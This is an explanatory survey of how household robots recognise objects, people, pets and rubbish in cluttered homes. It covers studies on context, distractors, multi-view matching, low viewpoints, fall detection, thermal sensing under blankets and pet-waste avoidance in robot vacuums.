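Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, dealt with the paste problem by pasting in both halves of the comparison. They separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet pictures and recombined them in two ways. In one set, called Mixed-Same, each object got a background from a picture of the same class, so a dog might stand on another dog's lawn. In the other, Mixed-Rand, the background came from a random class. Any harm from the cutting and pasting affects both sets, so it should mostly cancel out in the difference:

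$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

Networks did worse when the backgrounds were random, even though the objects were fully visible. They could also label pictures with the object removed, which shows how much information the backgrounds contained about the label.

The gap combines two effects, because a random background removes a helpful clue and may also add a misleading one. Comparing both sets with objects on a neutral background would separate these effects. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) includes such controls, placing each object on plain black, plain white or random noise with roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs. Its main finding is that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, which is how unrelated an object is to its setting. A cat should therefore be easier to recognise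 on a sofa than in a sink.

Context usually helps, so a good system uses it. The odds formula shows that context helps most when the evidence from the object itself is weak, as with a distant, blurred or half-covered shape, and when the pairings in the training pictures also hold in the home. A brown smudge next to a lead and a food bowl is probably the dog. People use much the same reasoning to identify a toddler from one leg behind a sofa.

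Context can raise average accuracy while concentrating the mistakes on one kind of object. With 50 garments for every cat, a program that labels every soft lump on a laundry pile "clothes" is right 98% of the time, but its recall for cats is zero because it finds none of them. An overall accuracy score would make this look like a success.

### Robots in untidy homes

Clutter can cause failures unrelated to recognition in robots with arms. In *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) tested a wheeled robot in ten homes, asking it to pick up named objects and drop them in named places. Someone first filmed the room with an iPhone. A detector found objects in each frame, and the program built a three-dimensional map of their positions and appearance. Given a request such as "grey eyeglass box", the robot drove to the best match on the map, computed possible grips, discarded those that weren't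 on the requested object and closed its gripper.

The team tested the robot in each home as they found it and then after each of two rounds of tidying.

| State of the home | Navigation errors | Manipulation errors |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 15% | 25% |
| After one round of tidying | 12% | 16% |
| After two rounds | 4% | 13% |

Overall success was 58.5% in the untouched homes and 82.4% in the tidiest condition.

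Most navigation errors came from the robot picking the wrong object from its map. This happened in 9.3% of attempts across all three conditions and was the most common single cause of failure. It is mainly a recognition problem, although the wording of the request also mattered. For example, "grey eye glass box" failed but "grey eyeglass box" worked. Manipulation errors were more often mechanical. The two-fingered gripper had trouble with flat things like books, the arm couldn't lift more than a kilogram, and it sometimes bumped into something on the way to a good grip. A few manipulation errors had a perceptual cause, since depth cameras work poorly on transparent objects.

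When tidying, Liu and colleagues also removed objects with ambiguous descriptions and moved others within the arm's reach. The improvement from 15% to 4% therefore combines the effects of less clutter, clearer requests and easier positions. The first step, from 15% to 12%, may be due to chance, because the 15% would have a standard error of almost 3 points even if all 171 reported attempts came from the untouched homes.

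### Extra objects on the table

Vision-language-action models don't produce labels that researchers can check, so researchers have to judge them by where the robot's arm goes. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested five such models in 6,000 simulated scenes. They added one to twelve distractors (objects the task didn't involve) from a standard set of 61 household items. To keep the tasks possible, they left gaps between objects, kept at least half of the target visible and removed anything that made the instruction ambiguous. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

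| Model | Original scenes | With distractors | With distractors, touching none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo (some tasks only) | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA (some tasks only) | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% |

Some failures were clearly perceptual. One arm picked up a screwdriver when the instruction was to move a spoon, and another took a blue tin of Spam instead of a green can of 7UP. The last column shows a different weakness, in that nearly four-fifths of CogACT's successes involved hitting something on the way. A model can recognise the spoon and still knock over whatever stands beside it, because it has no effective way of avoiding obstacles. In a home, such an arm could push a cat aside while fetching crumpled paper from the living-room floor.

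The models also failed at different stages. CogACT was better than π0 at reaching the right object but worse at gripping it. π0 sometimes stopped more than half a metre from the target, which suggests that it was heading for something else. SpatialVLA, π0 and CogACT often succeeded in different scenes, and at least one of them succeeded in about 67% of scenes.

Success rates fell steeply as the hidden share of the target rose to about 20%, then mostly levelled out, although SpatialVLA's rate fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion. An object that hides the target from the camera is also close to it and may block the gripper, so it is unclear from this test how much of the drop came from the missing view.

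In 216 scenes with a real arm, π0 sometimes went for the wrong object even when there was only one distractor. Its training for these tasks had used tables that held only the target. After Rasouli and colleagues trained it on 45 more demonstrations per skill, this time with distractors, its success rate rose from 47% to 65% and its collision rate fell from 38% to 27%. The lack of distractors in the original training therefore caused at least some of the failures.

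### Removing objects from the picture but not the table

Painting an object out of the robot's camera image while leaving it on the table changes only the model's visual input. If performance improves, the object must have been interfering with perception, broadly defined to include the selection of which object to attend to.

In *LENS*, Liao, Holladay and colleagues (2026) tested a robot model called π0.5 on a simulated task in which the robot has to move one particular bowl, described by its position. The robot succeeded 85% of the time with no extra objects, but only 50% of the time when more bowls were added. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, choose the objects that mattered, and painted over the others before passing the image to π0.5. This raised the success rate to 69%.

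Painting over the extra bowls recovered 19 of the 35 lost points, so at least that much of the loss was perceptual. The cause of the other 16 is less clear. The extra bowls could still get in the way of the arm, GPT-4o sometimes kept a bowl it should have removed, and painting may have left odd patches in the image. Since the distractors were copies of the target, the model was probably choosing the wrong bowl rather than confusing different kinds of things, such as a cat and a sock.

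The simulator supplied perfect outlines, which aren't available in a real home. A smaller test used a real robot arm and plush fruit, with a detector to find the objects. There, painting raised the number of successes from 2 to 18 out of 40 attempts.

Liao and colleagues also describe a problem with clutter that better recognition wouldn't have solved. In a simulated pushing task, they gave a controller the exact position of every object. It still slowed down drastically as they added objects, because each one adds possible contacts to calculate. With seven objects, it took over 4,000 seconds on average, compared with roughly 40 to 135 seconds when it considered only the relevant ones.

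Vo and colleagues report the largest perceptual loss. They trained several models on a real arm to put groceries in a bin, using demonstrations that each showed a single item on the table. All the models succeeded at least 80% of the time when tested with one item, but the ordinary ones fell below 10% with enough distractors. π0 succeeded 5% of the time with four distractors. With all the groceries still on the table, masking everything irrelevant in the camera images raised π0's success rate to 71%, and matching the target between the robot's two cameras raised it to 83%.

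Another of their tests suggests that the models failed in clutter because they had learned to ignore the item's name, not because clutter overwhelmed their vision. They put one item on the table, say ketchup, and asked for mustard. Nothing hid the ketchup or blended into it, yet the ordinary models picked it up anyway, often more than 75% of the time. In training, the named item had always been the only item, so a model could do perfectly by grabbing whatever was there.

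The same team measured the effect of surroundings by changing the table under a single, fully visible item. Scattering coloured paper over the table typically lowered the ordinary models' scores by 10 to 15 points, and a patterned tablecloth lowered them by another 5 to 15. The score of one model, π0.5, fell almost to zero with the coloured paper. A new backdrop behind the table had less effect on most of the models. These models had learned on one table, so the result is better evidence about narrow training than about context in general, but paper on the floor is common in homes with toddlers.

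### Looking again from somewhere else

A robot can recognise more objects in a cluttered scene by moving and looking again. In an example from *Data Association for Semantic World Modeling from Partial Views* (Wong, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2015), a detector working from one depth-camera image of a crowded table missed three objects hidden behind others and mislabelled two more. After combining detections from many positions, the program identified every object correctly. According to MIT News' *Vision system for household robots*, combining views let the system recognise four times as many objects as a single view did, with fewer misidentifications. Each scene had 20 to 30 images. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2015 and miss less from one position, so the gain today is probably smaller.

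The difficult part is working out which detections belong together. If the robot sees a sock from the door and a sock from the window, there may be one sock or two. Let $z$ be one way of assigning every detection to an object or to a false report. The probability of a particular set of objects is then a sum over all the possible assignments:

$$P(\text{objects} \mid \text{detections}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{objects} \mid z, \text{detections})\, P(z \mid \text{detections})$$

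The number of possible ways to match objects between views grows very quickly. MIT News gives an example with three objects in one view and four in the next, which allows 304 combinations. Wong and colleagues avoid listing them all by treating detections as points that cluster around real objects by position and type. Their program matches each object separately, then rechecks any objects that got the same match. This takes 32 comparisons in the example.

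Views from more angles help most directly with occlusion, because a towel that hides the cat's face from the sofa may leave it visible from the door. They can also help with clutter, since boxes that overlap from one side may look separate from another. They help much less with misleading context, because the cat is lying on laundry whichever way the robot approaches.

How much extra views help also depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If each view misses the cat 60% of the time, independently of the others, all five views miss it only 8% of the time ($0.6^5 \approx 0.08$). But a vacuum's ankle-height views are far from independent. If the towel hides the cat's face from every low angle, five views are no more likely to detect the cat than one. Combining them can even strengthen the error. Suppose each view favours "clothes" over "cat" by 2 to 1. A program that treats five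 such views as independent multiplies the odds to 32 to 1 and becomes much more confident in the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues' robot already combined views in roughly this way. Its map divided the room into 5 cm cubes, and for each cube it averaged the features from every frame of the iPhone video, giving more weight to confident detections. The robot still selected the wrong object from the map in 9.3% of attempts.

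A robot vacuum collects its 3 to 20 views of an object during normal cleaning. Pantazis and Salvaris matched these views by using the robot's position and the camera's geometry to project each detection box onto a floor plan. They assumed that overlapping boxes showed the same object. The method worked best when they ignored anything more than about 0.7 to 0.8 metres away, perhaps because distant boxes produced more false matches. In a pile, however, boxes around different objects also overlap, so the method could match a sock with a shoe it lies against. Training would then make their features more similar, even though the model needs to distinguish them on a cluttered floor.

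The network trained on paired views but labelled one crop at a time in the test, so the results don't show what a vacuum would gain by pooling its views before choosing a label. Pairing added 0.4 to 1.6 points with the two stronger training methods and 3.6 to 7.8 with the weakest. The best network reached 78.5% accuracy overall, but only 58.2% when each of the twelve categories counted equally, so it must have done much worse on some of the rarer ones.

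This matching also assumes that things stay where they are. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using only recent views as a simple fix. Liu and colleagues' map didn't change after the first scan. That is reasonable for a bookcase, but a cat may leave the laundry between passes. The program would then still have a record of a cat on the pile, and might have no record of a toddler who has just crawled into the robot's path.

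Sometimes no position gives a clear view. Banerjee told UW News that in very cluttered spaces a robot may have to move some objects, with its owner's permission, to see what is behind them. In the living room, the robot would have to pull at the laundry before detecting the cat in it.

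## People and pets on the floor, under covers and seen from below

A cat can be hard to recognise even on an empty floor. When it curls up with its nose under its tail, it has roughly the shape of a cushion, and its own body hides its legs and face. People's shapes vary nearly as much. Web photographs mostly show people upright and whole, from about eye level, but at home they also crawl, lie on the rug and sleep under blankets, and a robot vacuum approaches them at ankle height.

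Part of the difficulty is viewpoint, the position of the camera relative to the body. Suppose an adult walks up to a vacuum whose camera sits 8 cm above the floor, points straight ahead and covers 25 degrees above the horizontal. At a distance of $d$ metres, the highest point in the frame, in metres above the floor, is

$$h = 0.08 + d \tan 25^\circ$$

At a distance of half a metre, the camera's view reaches a height of only 31 cm, so it captures just an adult's feet and shins. An adult 1.7 metres tall would have to stand about 3.5 metres away to fit in the frame.

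Pose is how the parts of a body are arranged. A curled-up cat is hard to recognize because its legs are tucked underneath it, whichever side the robot approaches from. It is much easier to identify when it stretches out.

Covering is a kind of occlusion that a robot can't overcome by changing its viewpoint. From every side, a toddler asleep under a blanket looks like a toddler-sized lump with the blanket's colour and texture, so the robot needs some other evidence of the child, such as heat.

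### Cameras near the floor

In *Omobot*, Ahamad, Ataei and colleagues (2024) describe a robot they built for less than 700 dollars to patrol a home and look for people who have fallen. Its camera is 15 cm above the floor, but the ready-made network it uses, YOLOv8-Pose, was trained on COCO photographs, which were mostly taken from standing height. The network draws a box round each person and marks 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders, hips and ankles. The robot then follows a simple rule, reporting a fall if the box is wider than it is tall or if the shoulders and hips are nearly level with the feet.

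A rule like this depends heavily on viewpoint. Someone lying with their feet towards a low camera looks much shorter than they are, so their bounding box may be about as tall as it is wide.

Instead of retraining the network, the team warped each picture to look as if someone had taken it from a height of 1.5 metres. For points on a flat surface, a single 3 by 3 matrix $H$ is enough:

$$\alpha\, \mathbf{u}_2 = H\, \mathbf{u}_1$$

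Here $\mathbf{u}_1$ is a point's position in the robot's picture, $\mathbf{u}_2$ is its position in the new picture and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The matrix changes with the distance to the surface, so the program tries several distances and keeps the version for which the network's confidence is highest.

On 128 pictures from the robot, 62 of which showed a fall, warping raised accuracy by 6% with the smallest version of the network and by 12% with a larger one. Ahamad and colleagues also did the reverse, distorting COCO's test pictures as if the camera had tilted. At a tilt of 30 degrees, the score for finding people (average precision, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.911 to 0.638. The people and rooms were the same, so the drop must have come from the change of viewpoint or from flaws that the warping introduced.

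Warping can't restore a face that was outside the frame, and it is only approximate for bodies because they aren't flat. Keeping the most confident of several versions also gives the detector several chances to mistake a bag or a dog for a person. Ahamad and colleagues tested the method only on people, so the test doesn't measure the detection rate for cats and dogs at ankle height, which the owner of a robot vacuum would probably care about more.

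### Searching for people on the floor

Researchers have studied fallen people more than people in most other unusual poses at home, because an older person who falls alone may be unable to get up. Two 2017 studies put fall detectors on mobile robots. Their methods are now dated, but both used a series of simple steps, so their errors are fairly easy to trace.

*Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (Antonello, Carraro and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that detected fallen people with a depth camera, which records how far away each point is but not its colour. The camera was mounted 1.16 metres above the floor. The program kept everything up to 66 cm high, removed the floor and divided the rest into small patches. One classifier used each patch's shape to label it as part of a person or not. The program then grouped the patches likely to belong to a person,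 and a second classifier checked whether each group had the size and make-up of a person.

The team added two checks that a fixed camera can't make as easily. The robot rejected any "person" detected where its map showed furniture. It also combined its views as it drove, and reported a person only after at least five detections close together in space and time. The table shows single-frame results, before the views were combined. Neither classifier had been trained on data from the second laboratory, which had a sofa and more clutter. The simple method in the first row groups nearby points without sorting them into patches.

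| Method | Precision, first laboratory | Recall, first laboratory | Precision, second laboratory | Recall, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grouping | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Patches | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Patches and map | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

In the first laboratory, the map cut the share of false reports from 23% to 13%, though recall fell slightly. The map ruled out, for example, a tree trunk used as furniture, which is shaped much like someone lying down. After the robot combined its views, it found all four people on each of eight patrols and made one false report in total.

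Neither check would help much with a large dog asleep on the open floor. The dog isn't on the map, and if the classifiers mistook it for a person from every side, combining the views wouldn't correct the mistake. Antonello and colleagues had no animals in their tests.

Solbach and Tsotsos (2017), in *Vision-Based Fallen Person Detection for the Elderly*, used the pose of the body to detect falls. A network marked the body's joints in an ordinary picture, and a stereo camera (two lenses side by side) measured their distance from the camera. The program then estimated where the floor was and reported a fall if the average position of either all the joints or just the head and shoulders was less than 0.7 metres above the floor. The separate check on the head and shoulders catches someone who has slid off a couch with their legs still on it.

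They tested the system on 20 falls and 20 non-falls in an office, and on 30 of each in and around a home. It detected 91.2% of the falls in the office and 93.3% in the home. The home figure matches 28 of 30 falls, but no whole number of falls out of 20 gives 91.2%, so they may have counted frames or something else. They chose the 0.7-metre threshold because it worked best on the test data, which probably makes both scores a little too high.

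Most of the errors came from reflections on the floor, where the stereo camera couldn't measure depth. In these cases the system missed people who had fallen, though Solbach and Tsotsos call the errors false positives. The system detected these people when someone moved the robot to a different angle.

### Fall alarms in lived-in rooms

Laboratory tests include few of the ordinary movements that look like falls, so they are a poor way to measure false alarms. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) recorded a bedroom in everyday use for eight days with a microphone and a thermal camera, which records the heat objects give off. A simple program picked out moments with sound and movement and sent short clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a vision-language model with no special training for the task.

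The study compared Gemini with two detectors built from recordings of staged falls in a laboratory: a rule that flagged any warm shape that dropped quickly and stayed down, and a trained classifier. The laboratory column covers two people whose recordings were not used to build either detector.

| Detector | Falls found in the laboratory | Visible staged falls found in the bedroom | False alarms per day in the bedroom |
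|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| Rule for sudden drops | 94% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 |

The trained classifier had a perfect detection rate in the laboratory but would have been unbearable to live with in the bedroom. This is another case of distribution shift, although the camera differed as well as the occupants' behaviour.

Gemini raised no false alarms in 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life, but that result is still compatible with up to 1.2 false alarms a day. The count leaves out an afternoon of testing when Gemini did report a fall, after someone dropped behind the bed and came back on all fours. The two researchers founded the company that is developing the system.

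Most of the falls that Gemini missed in the bedroom were due to one sentence in its instructions, which said that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Junca and Junca had added it for a camera placed behind a bed, but Gemini also applied it to people lying along the edge of the frame. Without the sentence, Gemini found all nine visible falls and still raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips. But it reported a fall both times someone deliberately lay down on the floor.

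Gemini reported none of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor, because it had been instructed to look for a collapse. A patrolling robot will rarely be there when someone falls, so it needs to recognise people who are already on the floor.

Pose alone can't settle whether a person on the floor needs help. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) combined 15,000 staged, computer-generated and real accident videos. Models without special training detected the real falls about as well as models trained for the task, but they kept confusing people who had fallen with people who were just lying down. Models trained on generated scenes of people after a fall did substantially better, so the pictures must contain some useful clues.

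Asking the person is another option, but they may be asleep. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged home robot that starts a 60-second check if it detects someone lying down or with their eyes closed, and treats the situation as an emergency if nobody answers. The designers expect naps on the sofa to cause false alarms but haven't tested how often.

In *TaFall*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cheaper thermal sensor for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities for older people, and report a false alarm rate of 0.00126%. It's hard to tell from the percentage how often an alarm would disturb anyone. One decision a minute would mean a false alarm in each room about every 55 days, while counting each of the system's 20 frames a second as a decision would mean one every 66 minutes. The true figure is probably between the two, because one decision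 a minute would have produced about two false alarms in the whole trial, and the team describes five kinds of false alarm.

Some of the thermal sensor's false alarms came from hot objects in the room, and others from people bending down to pick something up. In one case a backpack blocked the heat from a person's back, so the program took the lower half of the body for the whole person. In another, someone got up from the bed and left the frame, and the program mistook the warm patch they left behind for them.

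There appears to be no published count of how often fall alarms have mistaken a pet for a person. Li and colleagues mention pets as a source of false alarms in systems that use radio waves, but none of the five causes in their own study involved pets, perhaps because there were none in the rooms. A dog that jumps off a bed and lies down could set off a false alarm, because the rule in the bedroom test was designed to detect a warm shape that drops quickly and stays down.

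Tests with fallen objects don't fill this gap either. In *HomeEmergency* (2025), a small robot searched four apartments in 30 trials, half with a fallen person and half with a fallen object such as a suitcase. The vision-language model that checked what the robot had found made no mistakes. But 15 falls without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. A suitcase also looks much less like a person than a sleeping dog does.

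### Children

The clearest figures on children come from street scenes, where researchers have tested self-driving cars' pedestrian detectors by age. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight detectors on four collections of street pictures. On average, the miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults (apparently in percentage points), and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. In an earlier comparison, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), the 24 most accurate detectors all missed children more often than adults.

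The 2019 study suggests several reasons for the gap. Children appear in fewer of the training pictures, partly because they are often at school when the pictures are taken. They are also smaller in the frame, and they run, play and bend down more than adults do. Indoors, a child is usually closer to the camera and looks larger, which should help. But infants and toddlers spend much of their time crawling or lying down, which street pictures rarely show, so the gap at home could be smaller or larger than 20 points.

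*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) separates the effects of size and pose. It groups pedestrians by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they face and which joints are hidden, then checks whether the differences in miss rate remain among people whose bounding boxes are about the same height. The same method would work for comparing crawling and standing toddlers.

Size causes a different problem when designers use it to filter out mistakes. Solbach and Tsotsos discarded any "person" whose box covered less than 1 square metre. They based this on a standard formula for the area of a person's skin in square metres, where $W$ is weight in kilograms and $H$ is height in centimetres:

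$$A = 0.007184 \times W^{0.425} \times H^{0.725}$$

Adults typically have an area of 1.4 to 1.9 square metres, while a toddler who weighs 12 kg and is 85 cm tall has an area of 0.52. Even a square box 85 cm on each side covers only 0.72 square metres, so the program would discard every toddler of that size. Without the area filter, it would probably report a standing toddler as fallen, because the average height of the joints would be below 0.7 metres.

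This hardly matters in a system for older people who live alone. The same filter probably keeps the system from counting most cats and dogs as fallen people, and a limit low enough to include the toddler would also include many dogs.

### Blankets, depth and heat

Liu and Ostadabbas (2019), in *Seeing Under the Cover*, tested how bedding affects ordinary and thermal cameras. Volunteers lay in bed uncovered, then under a sheet about 1 mm thick, then under a blanket about 3 mm thick. Networks estimated the positions of 14 joints. The covers greatly reduced accuracy with the ordinary camera but had little effect with the thermal camera, whose network placed 98.0% of joints to within a fifth of the torso's length. Training may explain some of the difference, because the thermal network was trained on images of 90 people, each lying in the same bed, and the other network on general photographs.

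A thermal camera can't see through a blanket. The body warms the blanket where they touch, and the camera records the warm patch. The heat spreads according to

$$\nabla^2 T = \frac{1}{a} \frac{\partial T}{\partial t}$$

where $T$ is temperature, $t$ is time and $a$ depends on the material. The time that warmth takes to get through therefore grows with the square of the thickness. A duvet 30 mm thick would take about a hundred times as long as a 3 mm blanket of the same material, and the team waited only 10 to 20 seconds after changing the covers. So a robot might not detect a toddler who has just crawled under a duvet.

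In *Simultaneously-Collected Multimodal Lying Pose Dataset* (2020), the team added a depth camera and a pressure mat. The best network located 94.2% of joints with the thermal camera and 96.6% with the depth camera. This time, a joint counted as correct if the network placed it within half the size of the head from its true position. All 109 volunteers were university students.

These figures measure how well the network located parts of the body, not how often it detected a person. Every picture showed a person in the bed, so the network was never tested on telling a person from a dog or a rolled-up duvet. The other public collections that *In-Bed Pose Estimation* (2024) reviews are also meant for locating body parts, and the earliest shows two mannequins. The 2017 home test did include a person on the floor under a blanket, whom the program correctly reported, but one success isn't enough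 to establish a detection rate.

Depth and thermal cameras both work in the dark but fail on different things. The table combines errors from these studies with inferences about cats, dogs and toddlers, which the studies did not test.

| Hard to tell apart | With a depth camera | With a thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| A curled cat and a cushion | Both are low and rounded. | The cat is warmer, unless it has only just left the cushion. |
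| A leg under a tightly stretched blanket and a gap | The blanket has the same surface over both. | The blanket is warm where the leg touches it. |
| A person in bed and a bed they have just left | The shape changes when they get up. | The bed stays warm for a while. |
| A person on a bed and one on the floor beside it | The heights differ. | They look nearly the same at low resolution. Gemini found none of 24 staged falls from a bed. |
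| A sleeping toddler and a dog of the same size | Both have a similar size and height. | Both are warm. |

Using both cameras would settle most of these cases, but in the last one the robot would still need to make out a face, a hand or a tail.

Depth cameras have particular trouble with anything low and flat. In one example from Solbach and Tsotsos, the floor-detection step classified a fallen person as part of the floor because the body was flat and barely sloped. Their program could still find the person in the ordinary image. A robot that relied on depth alone could filter out a sleeping cat along with the floor.

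Thermal cameras miss more people at lower resolutions, but makers may choose coarse sensors because they are cheap and protect privacy. In the laboratory recordings, Gemini found 69% of falls at 32 by 24 pixels, 48% at 16 by 12 and 34% at 8 by 6. Each pixel in a grid eight pixels across would cover about 37 cm at 3 metres if the view were 57 degrees wide, like the bedroom camera's. A curled cat would fill roughly one pixel, and a toddler lying at full length two or three.

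## Rubbish, a category that appearance does not settle

Whether an object is rubbish can depend on whether anyone is still using it. Of two identical paper napkins on the living-room floor, one may be rubbish left over from lunch and the other may belong to a dolls' tea party that is still going on. Being a person doesn't depend on circumstances in this way, so a toddler under a blanket is a person even if no camera can detect her.

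A thing is rubbish if its owner wants it thrown away, or would want that on noticing it, as with an unseen raisin under the sofa. Appearance is often very good evidence of what an owner wants, but the owner's wishes determine whether an object is rubbish, whereas they have no bearing on whether an animal is a cat. People who share a home may disagree. A parent may want a crumpled drawing thrown away while the child who made it wants to keep it, and the definition doesn't settle whether the drawing is rubbish until somebody decides whose wish counts.

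### Pairs that look alike

To a robot's camera at ankle height, a crumpled receipt and a crumpled drawing are both pale lumps about the size of a fist. A sharper camera could often distinguish them by the grey print on one and the orange crayon on the other, unless the marks are folded inside. But identifying them would not establish whether either is rubbish. The owner may need the receipt to return a coat, and the child may have tried to throw the drawing away. Crumpling is some evidence that paper is rubbish, because adults mostly crumple paper they have finished with. It is weaker evidence in a home with a toddler, because toddlers crumple any paper.

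An empty sweet wrapper and a foil-wrapped sweet are easier to sort. A robot could detect the sweet from the shape of the foil or the weight of the object, and almost everyone wants the empty wrapper thrown away and the sweet kept. Better sensing could therefore remove nearly all the mistakes.

The limit on what sensing can do is easy to write down. If $x$ is everything the robot's sensors record about a thing, then the highest accuracy any program can expect on things that produce the record $x$ is

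$$A(x) = \max\{P(\text{rubbish} \mid x),\ 1 - P(\text{rubbish} \mid x)\}$$

Suppose 100 balls of paper look the same to a robot vacuum, and their owners want 95 of them thrown away. The most accurate policy is to treat them all as rubbish, which is right 95% of the time and loses five wanted papers. More training won't improve that accuracy while the balls look the same. Losing a drawing is worse than leaving a tissue on the floor, so the most accurate policy may not be the best one.

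Suppose three of the five wanted papers are drawings, and these owners keep every drawing. A sharper camera would show the crayon on them, which would raise the ceiling to 98%. The other two papers are receipts that somebody needs, and they look exactly like receipts that nobody needs. To save them, the robot would need information that isn't in the image, such as that a coat doesn't fit and has to be returned.

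### How much litter is obvious

When Roborock announced its vacuum with an arm, Android Authority (2025) explained the idea by writing that "trash obviously belongs in the trash bin", and for a lot of litter that's true. Almost nobody wants to keep an apple core or a used tissue, so spotting this kind of rubbish is an ordinary recognition problem, with the usual difficulties of clutter, bad light and odd angles.

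The objection is weaker for paper, cardboard, string and small bits of plastic, any of which might be packaging or part of a game. Even a robot that is right 99% of the time will take about 37 wanted things a year if it collects ten things a day.

It's hard to say how often vision systems misjudge what is rubbish, because the usual evidence doesn't measure it. Photographs of litter can teach a network what wrappers and cans look like, but a person labelling a photograph can't ask whoever dropped the wrapper whether they still want it. A product reviewer who drops crumpled paper in front of a robot already knows that the paper is unwanted, so the test shows only whether the robot can recognise a ball of paper. Measuring the error rate would mean letting a robot collect things from floors that nobody had prepared, then asking the owners whether each one was rubbish.

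### Pet waste and the Roomba

Pet waste is close to the opposite case. Every owner wants it gone, so the only difficulty is recognising it. But knowing that something is rubbish isn't enough to decide what a robot should do, because a vacuum should leave pet waste where it is.

Early robot vacuums drove into pet waste and kept cleaning. Customers reported robots that smeared the mess along their whole route, according to Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*, and one owner's account went viral in 2016. In CNN's *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop all over your house*, another owner, Darby, described how her Roomba ran over a power cord in her office and kept circling, leaving tracks like crop circles. Her husband tried to clean the robot and failed, and they threw it out along with a rug and some power cords.

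iRobot first tried sensors for pressure and smell, as Apartment Therapy's *Good News* recounts. When those didn't work, the company turned to a camera and a network trained on pictures. That required a large library of photographs of waste, some real and some modelled in Play-Doh, and employees contributed pictures of their own pets' messes from different angles. Colin Angle, then the chief executive, put the number of Play-Doh models at "many, many thousands", as Popular Science quotes him. The company has elsewhere given a figure of over 100 physical models, so Angle may have been joking or thinking of the photographs. Models have an obvious advantage over web pictures, since an engineer can put one on any floor, in any light, and photograph it from the height of a robot.

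The result was the Roomba j7+, which went on sale in September 2021 for 849 dollars. iRobot sold it with the Pet Owner Official Promise, or P.O.O.P., under which the company would replace any j7+ that failed to avoid pet waste. The small print in *Introducing our promise to you & your pets* limits this to solid waste from a cat or dog within a year of purchase, and covers only a replacement robot, so it would not have paid for Darby's rug. In Europe, iRobot limited the promise to the original owner and to robots bought from the company or an authorised seller in one of nine listed countries. Later terms extend it to newer models, including the Roomba Max 705, but void it if the owner runs the robot without turning on waste avoidance.

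A guarantee like this sounds like evidence of high accuracy, but it's weaker evidence than it sounds. If a robot meets solid waste $n$ times in a year and fails to avoid it with probability $m$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

Suppose one buyer in ten has a pet that leaves five messes a year in the robot's way, and the other nine have none. With a miss rate of 2%, about 10% of the affected buyers would have an accident, or 1% of all buyers. If a replacement costs the company 400 dollars, the promise costs it about 4 dollars per robot sold. With a miss rate of 10%, the cost rises to about 16 dollars, which a company might still pay for the publicity. The promise shows that iRobot didn't expect a large number of claims, but it doesn't provide a useful estimate of the miss rate $m$. Popular Science, which covered the launch, gives no miss rate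 either.

A later robot from another company, Roborock's Saros Z70, provides better evidence that the category is manageable. In an obstacle test by the testing site RTINGS, it never touched the pet waste, although it ran over socks on carpet and got stuck on USB cords (*Roborock Saros Z70 Robot Vacuum Review*, 2025).

Pet waste was an easier problem than rubbish in general because its shapes and colours vary fairly little, the right response is the same in every home, and mistakes on the cautious side do little harm. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviewed the Z70 for The Verge, describes one such mistake in *I tested a robot vacuum with an arm, and my dog may never forgive me*. Her brown slipper appeared in the robot's log as pet waste, and it stayed on the floor. Excess caution works for a machine that only has to avoid things, but one that is supposed to tidy up achieves nothing by leaving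 everything alone.

### A vacuum that picks things up

The Saros Z70 went on sale in May 2025 as the first robot vacuum with a mechanical arm. A competitor, Dreame, was already demonstrating one that January, according to Stuff's *This vacuum cleaner has a robot arm to pick up your socks* (2025). The Z70's arm unfolds from a hatch in the top and grips an object with two pincers, and the robot carries the object to a place the owner has marked on a map. It takes shoes to one area and everything else to another, where the owner can put a supplied cardboard box.

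The arm picks up far fewer kinds of object than the robot recognises. BGR's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* lists rolled-up socks, small towels, crumpled tissues, paper balls and open slippers as objects it can pick up. The arm won't pick up a child's toy, a dog's ball or a cable, according to 9to5Google. Vacuum Wars' *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* notes that owners can teach the robot new objects, but only ones to avoid.

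The arm is also rated to lift only 300 grams, which Fortune notes is less than the weight of a can of cola. Roborock told BGR that the robot doesn't pick up fabrics from carpet, that it may not see or grip something as flat as a spread-out sock, and that its sensors can miss shiny, black or transparent things. It also keeps the arm folded if it detects anything within 45 cm above it, so it won't pick up a sock under a coffee table. The robot would probably leave a drawing leaning against a table leg alone, because it doesn't match anything on the list, but it might treat the same drawing as rubbish if a toddler had crumpled it into a paper ball.

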